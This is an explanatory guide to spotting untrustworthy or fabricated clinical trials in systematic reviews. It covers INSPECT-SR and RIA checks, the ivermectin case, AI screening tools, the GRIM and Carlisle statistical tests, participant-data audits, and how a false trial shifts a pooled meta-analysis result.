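The 21 checks are in the tool because experts judged them useful. The developers began with 116 candidates, tried most of them on real trials, and then surveyed specialists and likely users, 134 of whom completed the second round. The 29 checks that at least 80% of respondents rated highly for usefulness went on to further meetings, which reduced them to 21.

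Nobody knows the tool's error rate, including how often it leads users to reject a genuine trial. Wilkinson and colleagues rightly warn against measuring its accuracy by comparing users' judgements with retractions, because journals leave many untrustworthy trials unretracted. In the user test, 37 of the 40 people thought their own judgements were reasonable, which is weak evidence that the judgements were right. A better test would use trials whose patient records investigators have already audited.

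### What 72 checks found in 95 trials

Before choosing the final checks, the same project tried out a much longer list of 72. Assessors applied them to 95 trials from 50 Cochrane reviews (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing the feasibility and impact of clinical trial trustworthiness checks*). The assessors understood trial methods but did not have to be experts in research misconduct, and they had little or no familiarity with the topics of 23 of the reviews.

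They had no concerns about the authenticity of 60 trials, some concerns about 24 (25%) and serious concerns about six (6%). They gave no clear verdict on the other five. Only two of the 30 doubtful trials had a retraction notice or an expression of concern, so a perfect retraction check would have missed at least 28 of them.

Removing all 30 would have left 11 of the 50 analyses (22%) with no trials. The project considered only analyses with five or fewer trials, and 27 of the 50 had just one, so they were easily emptied. The figure also counts the removal of trials with only "some concerns", which INSPECT-SR would keep.

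Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that some of the suspicion was probably unwarranted. Assessors marked 21% of trials as failing or possibly failing a check for incorrect statistical results, but recalculating a result from rounded averages can give a slightly different answer even when the original is correct. They also marked 28% for implausible differences in how widely the two groups' starting characteristics varied. The recommended test for this gives too many false alarms when data are skewed, as many medical measurements are.

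The 32% of trials that raised some or serious concerns is therefore a poor estimate of the proportion of trials in Cochrane reviews that are false. The 6% figure is more informative but represents only six trials. Even if the assessors were right about all six, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 13%.

The comparison with risk of bias supports assessing trustworthiness separately. Concerns about authenticity had no clear relationship with six of the seven domains in Cochrane's older risk-of-bias tool. The seventh domain covers whether staff could foresee the next treatment assignment. Assessors had concerns more often about trials rated low-risk or unclear on this question than about trials rated high-risk. This would be expected if people who invent trials describe excellent methods, although one surprising result among seven could be chance. The comparison with GRADE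 ratings was too imprecise to show whether a relationship exists.

The checks more closely tied to the assessors' overall concerns included those for implausible starting characteristics, implausible outcomes, conflicting numbers within the paper, and recruitment that was too fast or too large for the area. Because the same people ran the checks and formed the overall view, these links show what persuaded them and are weaker evidence of what identifies a false trial.

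Assessing a trial took more than three hours in 42% of cases, so the final tool is much shorter. Several checks were also impractical for a review team. For example, assessors nearly always found it infeasible to compare patterns across everything an author has published, although such comparisons have exposed serial fabricators.

### Ivermectin for COVID-19

Reviews of ivermectin, a drug for parasitic infections, show what can happen when reviewers skip this step. Early in the pandemic, several trials reported far fewer deaths among COVID-19 patients who took the drug. Systematic reviews pooled these trials and reported a large reduction in deaths. Health authorities in the US, UK and EU later concluded that some of the trials were not authentic, according to Cochrane's *New tool detects problematic trials before they distort evidence*.

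People outside the journals and the review teams found the problems. Jack Lawrence, the student who exposed the Egyptian preprint, obtained the trial's individual participant data, the records for each patient. Besides the repeated records, he and other investigators found deaths dated before the trial began. Neither problem was visible in the averages printed in the paper. Lawrence and four colleagues argued in *The lesson of ivermectin* (2021) that meta-analyses based on summary data alone are inherently unreliable.

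The team behind Cochrane's own ivermectin review responded with a short screening tool, the Research Integrity Assessment (RIA), which Weibel, Popp and colleagues (2023) describe in *Identifying and managing problematic trials*. It has six steps in a fixed order:

1. Has anyone retracted the study or published an expression of concern?
2. Did the researchers register it before enrolling the first participant?
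3. Did a recognised ethics committee approve it, and did participants give written consent?
4. Are the authors plausible for a study of this kind? A trial with a single author is a warning sign, because one person could hardly have run it.
5. Does the paper describe the methods well enough to show that it really was randomised?
6. Are the results plausible?

At each step, the reviewers pass the trial, exclude it, or hold it while they write to the authors. An excluded trial does not need to go through the remaining steps.

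The team applied the tool to 25 trials for the review's first update. It included 11, held three and excluded 11 (44%). Nine were excluded because they were not prospectively registered. Of the other two, one had been retracted and one turned out not to be randomised.

Most of the trials behind the "more than 40%" figure that papers often quote were excluded for breaking a registration rule. Late registration is a fault because it lets researchers choose their outcomes after seeing the data, but honest teams also register late. Because the assessment could stop at the first failure, the nine exclusions don't show how many of those trials had implausible results.

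After the screening, the updated review found no clear effect on deaths. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (Mo, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents this as showing how fabricated trials distort a pooled result. That reading has little support, because Cochrane's first version, in July 2021, had already judged the evidence too uncertain to support ivermectin, and most of the retracted trials had never met its entry criteria. The updated search also brought in newer studies. Cochrane's review contrasts more sharply with other reviews that had pooled the suspect trials and reported a large benefit. Later high-quality trials, which appear to show modest or no benefit, are the best evidence that those reviews were wrong.

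RIA's registration rule was defensible for drug trials that began in 2020, when registration was free, familiar and expected. It would do much more harm if applied to other trials. In the study of 95 trials, 56% failed or possibly failed the check for prospective registration, so the rule could have removed about half of them. Some older trials ran before public registries existed. Weibel and colleagues recognise this problem and say reviewers could put older trials in a secondary analysis. INSPECT-SR avoids the problem by treating late registration as one of 21 possible problems.

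### Cochrane's policy and the choices for a doubtful trial

Since 2021, Cochrane's policy has been that reviewers should not include a potentially problematic trial, whether or not a journal has retracted it. *When beauty is but skin deep* (2021), the editorial that introduced the policy, gives the slowness of retraction as one reason not to wait for it. In a study of retracted papers in obstetrics and gynaecology, the median time to retraction was two years, and one paper stayed in the literature for 18 years.

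The policy originally did not specify a method for deciding which trials were problematic, and reviewers were slow to apply it. Among roughly 120 Cochrane reviews updated in 2022, 13% clearly described how they assessed or handled problematic studies and 3% used a trustworthiness tool. Cochrane endorsed INSPECT-SR in October 2025, according to Mo and colleagues. If a published review includes a doubtful trial, Cochrane advises reporting the concern to the journal that published the trial and encourages the review's authors to fully update the review using a tool such as INSPECT-SR.

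A team with a doubtful trial has four options, and it may use more than one.

| Option | When it fits | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Write to the trial's authors | A missing or conflicting detail that they could explain | Replies are slow or never come, and someone who invented a trial can also invent an explanation |
| Hold the trial as "awaiting classification" | An expression of concern, or a question that the authors have not answered | The trial stays out of the result without a decision, sometimes for years |
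| Exclude it | A retraction, or serious concerns that two reviewers share | The review may lose genuine evidence |
| Include it only in a secondary analysis | Some concerns, but no decisive problem | Readers can choose whichever result they prefer |

The first step should usually be to write to the authors and ask for things they could easily supply if the trial took place, such as the ethics committee's name and approval number, the date they submitted the registration, and the individual participant data. The submission date matters because registries can take time to publish an entry. During the pandemic, such delays could make a registration look late even though the authors had submitted it on time.

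If nobody replies, reviewers using RIA keep the trial on hold. Those using INSPECT-SR judge it on the evidence they have, so a trial with unresolved but moderate doubts usually goes into the secondary analysis. The second approach is better for most reviews because it forces a decision and lets readers see whether that decision affects the results. A team that prefers to hold trials should set a deadline in its protocol and state what happens when it passes.

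An author's failure to respond is not, on its own, a good reason to suspect fraud. Authors change jobs, retire and lose old files, and many are not allowed to share patient records. In the study of 95 trials, 81% failed or possibly failed a check for publicly available data, so reviewers can't tell false trials from ordinary ones by whether their data are public.

### Wrongful exclusion and contamination

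A false trial left in a review can change how doctors treat patients. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommended the Fetal Pillow, a balloon that lifts the baby's head during a difficult caesarean, but reversed the recommendation after a journal retracted a trial of the device. Wilkinson and colleagues think a trustworthiness assessment might have caught the trial earlier, because the trial appears to contain statistical anomalies, some visible in the abstract.

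*Authoring and Management of Transparent Research Integrity Assessments* (Markovic, Indukuri and colleagues, 2026) cites an exercise in which Cochrane reviewers removed 25% of the trials by applying an earlier checklist, and a third of the reviews then needed new findings. This shows how much can depend on the assessment, but it is not evidence that the assessment was right, because the findings would have changed by the same amount if half of the excluded trials had been genuine.

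Wrongly excluding a trial wastes the time its participants gave and the risks they took. If that was the only trial of a treatment, the review reports no evidence, and doctors may withhold a treatment that works. Exclusion also harms the researchers who ran the trial. Wilkinson and colleagues state that concerns about a trial are not an accusation of misconduct, but this is unlikely to reassure a researcher whose trial is publicly listed under "serious concerns".

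This harm probably falls unevenly. Teams in poorer countries are less likely to have a statistician, an editor who is a native English speaker or staff who handle registration, so their honest trials may trigger more checks. Signals based on people and places are the most likely to be unfair. INSPECT-SR asks whether the team's other studies have raised concerns. That is reasonable when the same person controlled the data, but much less so when the link is a junior co-author. Mo and colleagues warn that scores for authors and institutions are especially prone to unfair attribution and should never be used as automatic verdicts.

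A review can restore an excluded trial once its authors produce the records, whereas a false result that has reached guidelines is harder to withdraw. This favours excluding trials that raise serious concerns, provided the concerns are specific enough for the authors to answer. For example, a discrepancy between 12 deaths in the text and seven in the table gives them something to explain, unlike a general complaint that the data look too good.

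The rules for acting on a paper-mill flag also make this process fairer. Under those rules, the team ignores the authors' country, judges each trial before knowing how it affects the result, and reports what it could not verify without accusing anyone. The team should also apply the same checks to every trial, including those from famous hospitals, and should not exclude a trial solely because of poor English or late registration.

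### What AI can take over

Mo and colleagues propose a workflow in which software does the early screening and people make the decisions. It has three layers of signals:

- **The article:** as studies enter the review, software looks for retractions, duplicate publication, and odd text or images.
- **The trial:** when reviewers read the full text, software compares the paper with its registration, including the planned outcomes, sample size, dates and ethics approval.
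- **The network:** software uses the records of authors, institutions and journals to suggest which trials people should examine first.

Reviewers would then apply INSPECT-SR "preferentially" to the flagged trials and use detailed statistical or image analysis if doubts remained. Nobody has tested this workflow as a whole, and Mo and colleagues found no integrated system that could run it.

The weakest point of Mo and colleagues' workflow is its preference for flagged trials when selecting trials for human assessment. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend INSPECT-SR for every eligible trial. The difference matters most for careful fabrications because, as Mo and colleagues note, arithmetic checks will not detect invented data that are plausible and correctly analysed. Such a trial might raise no automatic flag and could then miss human assessment too. It would be safer to have people assess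 every trial and use the software's flags to decide the order.

Some of the 21 checks are much better suited to automation than others. The study of 95 trials suggested that statistical checks would be easier to automate than those that require subject knowledge, and the division below follows that principle.

| Checks | What software can do | What a person still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Notices | Search retraction records and public comments for the paper and its authors | Whether a notice on another paper matters here |
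| Registration | Find the entry and compare its dates, outcomes and sample size with the paper | Whether a difference has an innocent explanation |
| Ethics, recruitment and resources | Extract the names, dates and numbers | Whether that hospital could have run that trial |
| Text and figures | Search for matching passages and images | Whether the reuse is legitimate |
| Arithmetic in the results | Recalculate totals, averages and test results | Whether the numbers went in correctly, and whether rounding explains a mismatch |
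| Plausibility of the results | Point out unusual values | Whether those values could occur in real patients |

The most developed tool is INSPECT-AI, which Markovic and colleagues built around INSPECT-SR. A reviewer uploads a PDF, and a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracts details such as the registration number and recruitment dates, with a short explanation for each. Ordinary code then searches Retraction Watch, two sources of registry records and PubPeer, a site where readers comment on published papers. Fixed rules turn the findings into suggestions, such as a concern about registration if the trial was registered after recruitment began. The reviewer accepts, changes or overrides each suggestion and writes a reason.

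This division of labour is sensible because the model only extracts information from the paper and doesn't judge whether the trial is genuine. But the model's accuracy is unknown. In a pilot in late 2025, 13 volunteers used it to make 104 assessments of 69 papers. Nine found it fairly or very user-friendly, and none found it difficult, but the pilot didn't measure whether the model extracted the right dates or whether reviewers noticed when it didn't. Reviewers who see a suggested answer first may also be slower to disagree with it.

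Markovic and colleagues have published 140 assessments of 95 papers, which others could use to test newer models. However, the assessors saw INSPECT-AI's suggestions while they worked, so a model's agreement with their verdicts would partly measure its agreement with INSPECT-AI.

Tests of related tasks give some idea of where a model would fail. *Kurate* (Vowels and Cummins, 2026) tested a system that grades the quality of trials by comparing papers with their registrations and protocols. The details the system extracted matched expert labels 91% of the time for protocols and 79% for published results, but only about 62% for confidence intervals and percentages in published results. The last figure is low partly because many of the marked passages contained several numbers and no single right answer. Still, one misread digit can make an honest trial's results look impossible, so a person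 should compare the extracted numbers with the paper before any program checks them.

The system also decides whether each paper should count as evidence. It excluded 2,287 of 4,347 papers, including 72 of the 280 it had given its top grade. The accuracy figures cover only extraction, not these exclusions. The system also assesses each study's design and reporting, but a fabricated trial can do well on both.

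Models also have trouble noticing what is missing from a paper. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) tested them on a standard reporting checklist for trials. Most models scored above 0.85 out of 1 at recognising properly reported items, but they rarely scored above 0.40 on items that were missing or inadequate. Newer models may do better than these 2025 ones, but several trustworthiness checks depend on noticing that something is missing, such as an approval number.

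Software without a language model can fail in a different way, by applying the rules too rigidly. bayesma, a package for the statistical language R, automates four of the 21 checks and leaves the other 17 to the reviewer. Its documentation includes a simulated trial with 150 participants in each group, but the trial's numbers account for only 147 in one group and 146 in the other. The package rates the trial as "serious concerns" overall and drops it from the suggested main analysis. Under INSPECT-SR, one "yes" should not automatically lead to that judgement, and a few participants may be unaccounted for because they withdrew their consent. A team that uses such a package should treat every "serious" rating as a reason to examine the trial.

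There is still no good published evidence that an AI system can judge whether a trial is genuine. A team can test a tool's data extraction on 20 trials it has already assessed by hand, by comparing the tool's registration numbers, dates and participant counts with its own. These should include several unregistered trials, because a tool that invents a registration number or takes one from another study will make an unregistered trial look sound.

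## Checking a trial's reported numbers

Many numbers in a trial report limit one another. A mean depends on how many people were measured, a p-value follows from a test statistic, and random assignment makes very large or very small starting differences between the groups unlikely. Several INSPECT-SR checks use these limits, and a reviewer can run them on a published paper with a short script. They are better at finding errors than fraud, because most of the patterns they detect also have innocent causes.

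### Impossible means

If 20 people each give a whole-number score, the scores add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives a mean of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so a mean of 3.47 is impossible. Nick Brown and James Heathers turned this into the GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means).

A reader can test a mean by taking the range of values that would round to it, multiplying both ends by the number of people, and looking for a whole number in between. A printed 3.47 could be anything from 3.465 up to, but not including, 3.475. For 20 people, multiplying gives 69.3 to 69.5, which contains no whole number.

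GRIM works best on small groups. With 20 people, only 20 of every 100 two-decimal means are possible, so a mean chosen at random would fail 80% of the time. With 90 people it would fail about 10% of the time, and with 100 or more it would always pass. A related test, GRIMMER, checks standard deviations (SDs), which measure how widely scores spread around the mean. Its results depend more than GRIM's on rounding and on the formula used to calculate the SD.

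The GRIM test does not apply to measurements that can include decimals. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) warns that even age may be a decimal if the researchers calculated it from dates of birth. It also describes a dispute over experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic found several impossible means, but the researchers replied that each participant's score combined two or three ratings. Dividing by the number of ratings instead of the number of people made some of those means possible.

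Missing answers also cause false alarms, because the check should use the number of people who answered that question. Missing final zeros cause them too, because they leave the rounding unclear. For 16 people, a mean of 3.4 is possible if the authors rounded to one decimal place, but impossible if they meant 3.40.

A mean can fail GRIM because of how it was rounded. In a trial of relaxation for people with cancer, each group had 40 patients scored on a whole-number scale, and the reported means of 5.67 and 5.77 both fail. But totals of 227 and 231 give exactly 5.675 and 5.775, so an author who dropped the last digit instead of rounding up would have reported the same two means. The journal later retracted the paper after concerns about its data and p-values, but the GRIM failures alone would have been weak grounds for retraction.

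Software can't determine whether the GRIM test applies to a given measure. In bayesma's simulated example, two of one trial's four GRIM failures are pain scores on a visual analogue scale, on which patients mark a point along a line. Staff often record the point's position with decimals. If they did so here, those two failures aren't evidence of an error, because GRIM assumes whole-number data.

### Recalculating p-values

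A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if only chance were at work. Readers can recalculate it from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom, which papers often print beside it. bayesma's documentation gives the example of a chi-squared statistic of 3.84 with one degree of freedom, for which the correct p-value is 0.050. Printing 0.004 instead would make a borderline result look strong.

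Many medical papers give no test statistic, so the reviewer has to recalculate the result from the means, SDs and group sizes, or from the number of patients who had the outcome. To do this, the reviewer must know which test the authors used. An analysis that adjusts for age will rightly give a different answer from a simple comparison.

Wrong p-values are too common to be a good sign of fraud. *Statistical inconsistency* reports that statcheck, a program that recalculates p-values, found at least one mismatch in about half of psychology papers that used significance tests. About one paper in eight had a mismatch large enough to change a conclusion. A reviewer should still correct any errors that affect the review, whatever the cause.

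### Rebuilding possible datasets

SPRITE (sample parameter reconstruction via iterative techniques) generates sets of individual scores that could have produced a reported mean and SD. It starts with a set that has the right number of people, the right mean and no score outside the scale. It then raises one score and lowers another by the same amount, which leaves the mean unchanged, and repeats this until the SD also matches. The reviewer runs it many times and looks for features that the resulting datasets share.

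Suppose a trial reports pain scores for 20 patients recovering from the same minor operation, on a whole-number scale from 0 to 10, with a mean of 1.50 and an SD of 3.66. These figures are possible only if 17 patients had no pain and three had the worst pain possible. A clinician can judge whether that is believable. Usually many datasets fit the reported figures, and SPRITE cannot identify the real one. It also shares GRIM's assumptions about whole-number scores and group sizes.

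### Comparing the groups at the start

John Carlisle, a consultant anaesthetist in England, developed a method that compares a trial's groups as they were before treatment. At that point, properly randomised groups differ only by chance, and chance produces differences of predictable sizes. This table shows the starting characteristics in an invented trial with 50 people in each group.

| Measurement | Drug group, mean (SD) | Placebo group, mean (SD) | p-value |
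|---|---|---|---|
| Age, years | 54.2 (10.1) | 54.3 (9.9) | 0.96 |
| Weight, kg | 71.6 (12.2) | 71.4 (11.8) | 0.93 |
| Systolic blood pressure, mmHg | 131.5 (14.8) | 131.2 (15.2) | 0.92 |
| Resting heart rate, beats per minute | 74.1 (9.2) | 74.3 (8.8) | 0.91 |

No single row is remarkable. Under random assignment a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so one in 25 will be 0.96 or higher. Four values above 0.9 in the same trial are much less likely. Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, describe how Carlisle's method turns such a table into one number:

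1. Collect the mean, SD and group size for each continuous measurement taken before treatment.
2. Calculate a p-value for each measurement in two or three ways: a computer simulation, an analysis of variance and, for trials with two groups, a t-test.
3. Subtract each p-value from 1, so that similar groups score near 0 and different groups near 1. For each measurement, keep the value closest to 0.5, which is the least suspicious.
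4. Convert the values to z-scores, which give their positions on a normal curve. Add these up, divide by the square root of how many there are, and convert the result back to a probability.
5. Treat a final value very close to 0 as a sign that the groups are too alike, and one very close to 1 as a sign that they are too different.

The t-test p-values alone give the invented trial z-scores of -1.75, -1.50, -1.41 and -1.35. Their sum, -6.01, divided by 2 is -3.01, which corresponds to a probability of 0.0013. If the four measurements were independent, only about one properly randomised trial in 750 would have groups this similar.

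The probability is only a rough guide because it depends on the formula used in step 4. For six simulated p-values between 0.81 and 0.95, that formula gives about 0.0004, ten times the 0.00004 that bayesma gets with Fisher's formula.

The method has exposed problems in published trials. In 2012 Carlisle applied it to the trials of Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist, and journals have since retracted 172 of Fujii's papers. The Association of Anaesthetists' *Carlisle Method highlights new spate of data inaccuracies in medical trials* describes the method's later use on papers by Schietroma's group. Those papers had informed World Health Organization guidelines on giving extra oxygen around surgery. Journals have retracted them, and the organization has revised its guidelines.

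### The analysis of 5,087 trials

In *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling*, Carlisle (2017) applied the method to 5,087 trials published between 2000 and 2015 in six anaesthesia journals, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Chance alone would put 10% of trials within 0.05 of either end of the scale, but 15.2% of the 5,015 unretracted trials and 43% of the 72 retracted trials fell in those ranges.

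The gap between retracted and unretracted trials is evidence that the method detects something real, but the method sorts individual trials poorly. At a threshold of 1 in 10,000, it flagged only eight of the 72 retracted trials, seven of them Fujii's. It also flagged 82 unretracted trials, when chance would produce about one. Some retracted trials may have had sound data, since journals also retract for reasons such as missing ethics approval.

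For 43 unretracted trials, the probability was below 1 in 10^15. Chance can't plausibly explain a probability that low, but honest error can. The *New England Journal of Medicine* investigated PREDIMED, a large trial of the Mediterranean diet, after the method gave a probability below 1 in 10^21. The journal retracted the paper because the researchers had not randomised every participant individually, then published a corrected version.

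### Objections to Carlisle's method

The statistician Stephen Senn (2017) raised the best-known objection in *Fishing for fakes with Fisher*, which is that measurements on the same people are often correlated. If chance puts more tall people in one group, that group will probably also be heavier, so the height and weight rows of the table partly reflect the same chance imbalance. *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials* separates the assumption that each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which randomisation ensures, from the assumption that the p-values are independent, which it doesn't.

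If k z-scores all have a correlation of r with one another, the combined z-score is too large by a factor of √(1 + (k − 1)r). With a correlation of 0.3 in the invented trial, the factor is 1.38, and the one-in-750 result becomes about one in 70. A correlation of 0.3 is a fairly strong assumption, because the z-scores ignore the direction of each difference and are therefore less correlated than the measurements. Two measurements with a correlation of 0.5 give z-scores with a correlation of at most 0.25.

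In *Correlation among baseline variables yields non-uniformity of p-values*, Betensky and Chiou (2017) simulated properly randomised versions of 33 trials by a group whose work others had questioned. They found that even moderate correlation among baseline variables could substantially raise the number of false alarms.

Klang and Olsson tested several objections on 568 trials from all fields of medicine that PubMed indexed in February 2022. Of these, 26.2% fell within 0.05 of either end, again compared with an expected 10%. The figure dropped to 22.9% when they assumed a correlation of 0.2 between all measurements, and to 17.1% at 0.4. It fell below 10% only at 0.8, and it is implausible that every pair of measurements in a trial would be so strongly correlated. Correlation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole excess.

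Trials with more than seven measurements were flagged nearly twice as often as the others (34.6% against 18.9%). Correlation would produce this pattern, because the factor above grows with the number of measurements. Misprints would also produce it, because trials with more measurements have more numbers that could be misprinted.

Authors also confuse the SD with the standard error, which is the SD divided by the square root of the group size. Suppose two groups of 50 have mean ages one year apart and an SD of 10 years. The p-value is 0.62. If the paper reports the standard error, 1.4, as the SD, the p-value becomes 0.0006 and the groups look implausibly different. Klang and Olsson found that such mix-ups could account for 32 of their 149 extreme trials. Excluding those, 20.6% of trials were still extreme.

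Rounding can make groups look too alike. Mean ages of 54.6 and 55.4 both round to 55, so a true p-value of 0.69 can appear to be 1.00. Carlisle's simulation step is meant to deal with this. Klang and Olsson found no significant difference between trials that reported more and fewer decimal places, but their p-value of 0.07 doesn't rule out a difference.

Senn raised two more objections. Many trials deliberately balance their groups within each hospital, which can make the groups more alike than simple randomisation would. Journals also prefer positive results, which partly reflect lucky differences between groups at the start, so published trials are not a random sample of all trials. Klang and Olsson saw no sign that stratified randomisation, a common form of deliberate balancing, mattered in their sample, but they did not test the effect of publication.

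Carlisle replied to Senn that the 2017 paper tested a statistical model and did not try to count fabrications. He expected wrong assumptions in the model to explain most of the excess, honest errors a little, and fabrication perhaps a tiny part. His explanation is a better reading of Klang and Olsson's result than their own conclusion that it indicates problems with randomisation. Their excess was largest among trials whose groups looked too different, and that part shrank from 18.3% to 14.1% of trials when they used Fisher's formula.

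A review team can use the method to choose which trials to ask about, but should not exclude a trial on that result alone. In a review of 30 trials like those in the 2022 sample, a threshold of 0.01 at each end would flag about five. The team should check each flagged trial first for a mislabelled standard error and then for closely related measurements, before asking the authors how they assigned participants. Passing the check is also not evidence that a trial is genuine. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values*, a 2025 reanalysis of spine trials, criticises an earlier study for claiming that readers could generally assume such trials were genuine.

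### What individual participant data reveal

The best evidence on how much these checks miss comes from the journal *Anaesthesia*, where Carlisle is an editor. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2020, printed in 2021), Carlisle assessed all 526 trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. He had spreadsheets of individual participant data for 153 of them.

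John Carlisle counted copied tables, duplicated rows, impossible values and wrong calculations as "false data", whether or not anyone had meant to deceive. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought its false data were bad enough that a journal would have retracted the paper.

| | False data found | Judged a "zombie" |
|---|---|---|
| 153 trials with participant data | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| 373 trials without participant data | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

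The two groups are not directly comparable. At first the journal asked for spreadsheets only when a trial looked suspicious. From early 2019 it asked for them routinely, but only from the seven countries that it said submitted the most manuscripts: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. The requests prompted by suspicion explain little of the gap, because only 16 of the 153 spreadsheets came from the first period. Carlisle still found false data in about 43% of the 137 later spreadsheets and judged 26% of those trials to be zombies.

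A fairer comparison includes every submission, with or without a spreadsheet. Carlisle found false data in 4% of trials submitted before the change in policy and 29% of those submitted after it. His growing experience may have contributed, but the most likely explanation is that many problems in the earlier trials went unseen. Screening the summary figures for a baseline probability of 0.01 or less would have missed 61 of the 73 trials with false data (84%).

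The three zombies that he identified without a spreadsheet had unusually obvious faults. One had copied data and graphs from a published paper. In another, 21 of 23 p-values were wrong. The third reported 32 rates, such as 26 out of 100 patients, and every numerator was even. If odd and even numerators were equally likely, all 32 would be even in about one in four billion trials.

Spreadsheets contain many more patterns, but finding them takes time. *Anaesthesia* had already published one trial when Carlisle received its spreadsheet of 536 rows and 91 columns. He spent more than 24 hours on the file and found copied blocks only after sorting the rows by age, height and weight. In another trial, he didn't notice repeated sequences until the fourth revision of the paper. Its authors then said an uncredited medical student had made up the numbers.

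The 44% and 26% are not rates of fraud. Carlisle says that the zombie label is his opinion and covers incompetence as well as lying. Mo and colleagues are therefore wrong to report that 26% of the trials contained fabricated data. Carlisle also found false data more often in trials from some countries than from others, but he knew where each trial came from and acknowledges that this may have influenced his judgment.

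Carlisle found that 24 of the trials with false data were later published despite rejection, mostly in other journals, and 15 of the 24 were trials he had called zombies. Systematic reviewers usually encounter such trials after publication. Bramley (2024) concludes in *Risk of bias and problematic trials* that identifying problematic trials often depends on participant data, which are often unavailable by then. Journals are better placed to request these data because authors still want them to publish their work. For nine months from June 2023, *Anaesthesia* requested participant data and analysis code for every trial it sent to peer review (Bramley, 2024, *Ask, and it shall be given you*).

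### AI-generated trial data

Much of what Carlisle found in his audit was copied data, and the audit ended before language models could produce a convincing spreadsheet. A model can now generate plausible records for a whole trial without copying any. If those records are analysed correctly, the reported numbers will pass GRIM and the p-value check.

In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) tested whether forensic checks could recognise synthetic data. They used GPT-4o in November 2024 to create datasets for three fictional eye studies. The first 12 datasets failed about a third of the checks. Another 12, which the researchers designed to avoid detection, failed about one in 20, and four of them passed as authentic.

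Twelve datasets are too few to estimate how often invented data would escape detection, and the researchers knew which checks the data had to pass. But GPT-4o is far behind the models of late 2026, so the result probably understates what is possible now. Forensic checks are still worth running because they catch careless fabrication and honest mistakes. However, passing them is weaker evidence that a recent trial's data are genuine than it would have been in 2020.

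*Scientific slop*, a 2026 article on genomics, says that plausible data are easy to generate but slow to check, and that checking often requires raw files or biological samples. For a trial, the useful records are those the authors did not create alone, such as the data system's log of when staff entered and changed each value, original files from scanners and laboratory machines, pharmacy records of the drugs dispensed, and signed consent forms. These are harder to fake than a spreadsheet, which one person can invent, because making them match would require access to the hospital's pharmacy, laboratory and clinic.

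Reviewers will rarely see these records, since most contain private information. They can ask the hospital or ethics committee to confirm that the trial took place and how many people joined it, using contact details found independently of the paper, but this often fails. Carlisle reports that *Anaesthesia*'s editors spent many fruitless hours trying to reach ethics committees and regulators abroad, and that one institution had still not completed an investigation more than a year after the journal requested it. A review team with limited time should start with the trials that carry the most weight in its main analysis.

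## Measuring how much false trials change the pooled result

A review team that can't establish whether a trial took place can still measure how much the trial affects the conclusion by pooling the results with and without it. The doubt matters little if the two pooled results agree, but if they differ, the trial is worth the letters, phone calls and data requests that the team can't make for every study. How much one trial can change the pooled result depends on the weight it gets in the pooling.

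### How an invented trial gets its weight

Most meta-analyses are weighted averages. Under the most common scheme, inverse-variance weighting, each trial's weight is 1/SE², where SE is the standard error of its result, a measure of imprecision. Halving a trial's standard error therefore quadruples its weight. The pooled result is the sum of each result multiplied by its weight, divided by the sum of the weights. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, that this choice of weights makes the pooled estimate as precise as possible.

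The formula includes no check on the reported standard error. For an outcome such as relapse, the standard error depends only on how many patients and relapses each group had, so someone inventing a trial can give it more weight just by reporting more patients and relapses.

Suppose five trials compare a drug with placebo for preventing relapse. Each reports an odds ratio, the odds of relapse on the drug divided by the odds on placebo, so 1 means no difference and a lower value favours the drug. The pooling uses the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, so 0 means no difference. Four trials are sound, and each found 44 relapses among 89 patients in each group, which gives a log odds ratio of 0 and a standard error of 0.30. The fifth, which is invented, reports 64 relapses among 224 patients on the drug and 112 among 224 on placebo, which gives an odds ratio of 0.40, a log odds ratio of −0.92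 and a standard error of 0.20.

Each sound trial has a weight of 1/0.30², or 11.1, and the four together have 44.4. The false trial has a weight of 1/0.20², or 25, which is 36% of the total of 69.4. The pooled log odds ratio is 25 × (−0.92) / 69.4 = −0.33, which converts to an odds ratio of 0.72. Its standard error is 1/√69.4, or 0.12, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.57 to 0.91. The review would report that the drug works, even though the four sound trials found no effect.

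A quick way to judge a doubtful trial is to calculate how far it moves the pooled log odds ratio, which is its share of the weight multiplied by the gap between its log odds ratio and the average of the others. Here that is 0.36 × (−0.92), or −0.33 again. With 5% of the weight, the same trial would have moved the odds ratio only from 1.00 to about 0.96.

### Why the random-effects result differs

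The calculation above is a fixed-effect meta-analysis. Its confidence interval assumes that all five trials estimate the same true effect and that their results differ only by chance. A random-effects meta-analysis assumes that the true effect varies from trial to trial, and it estimates the average of those effects. It adds the variance between trials, called τ² (tau-squared), to each trial's own variance before calculating the weights.

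The simplest way to estimate τ² is the DerSimonian–Laird method. It squares each trial's distance from the fixed-effect result, multiplies the square by the trial's weight and adds up the results. Five trials that differed only by chance would give a total of about 4, and these give 13.5. The method divides the excess, 9.5, by a scaling factor calculated from the weights (53.3 here), so τ² is 0.18. Adding τ² to each trial's variance raises it from 0.09 to 0.27 for the sound trials and from 0.04 to 0.22 for the false one. This brings the weights much closer together, so the false trial's share falls from 36% to about 23%.

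| Analysis | False trial's share of the weight | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Four sound trials | None | 1.00 (0.75 to 1.34) |
| All five, fixed-effect | 36% | 0.72 (0.57 to 0.91) |
| All five, random-effects (DerSimonian–Laird) | 23% | 0.81 (0.52 to 1.26) |
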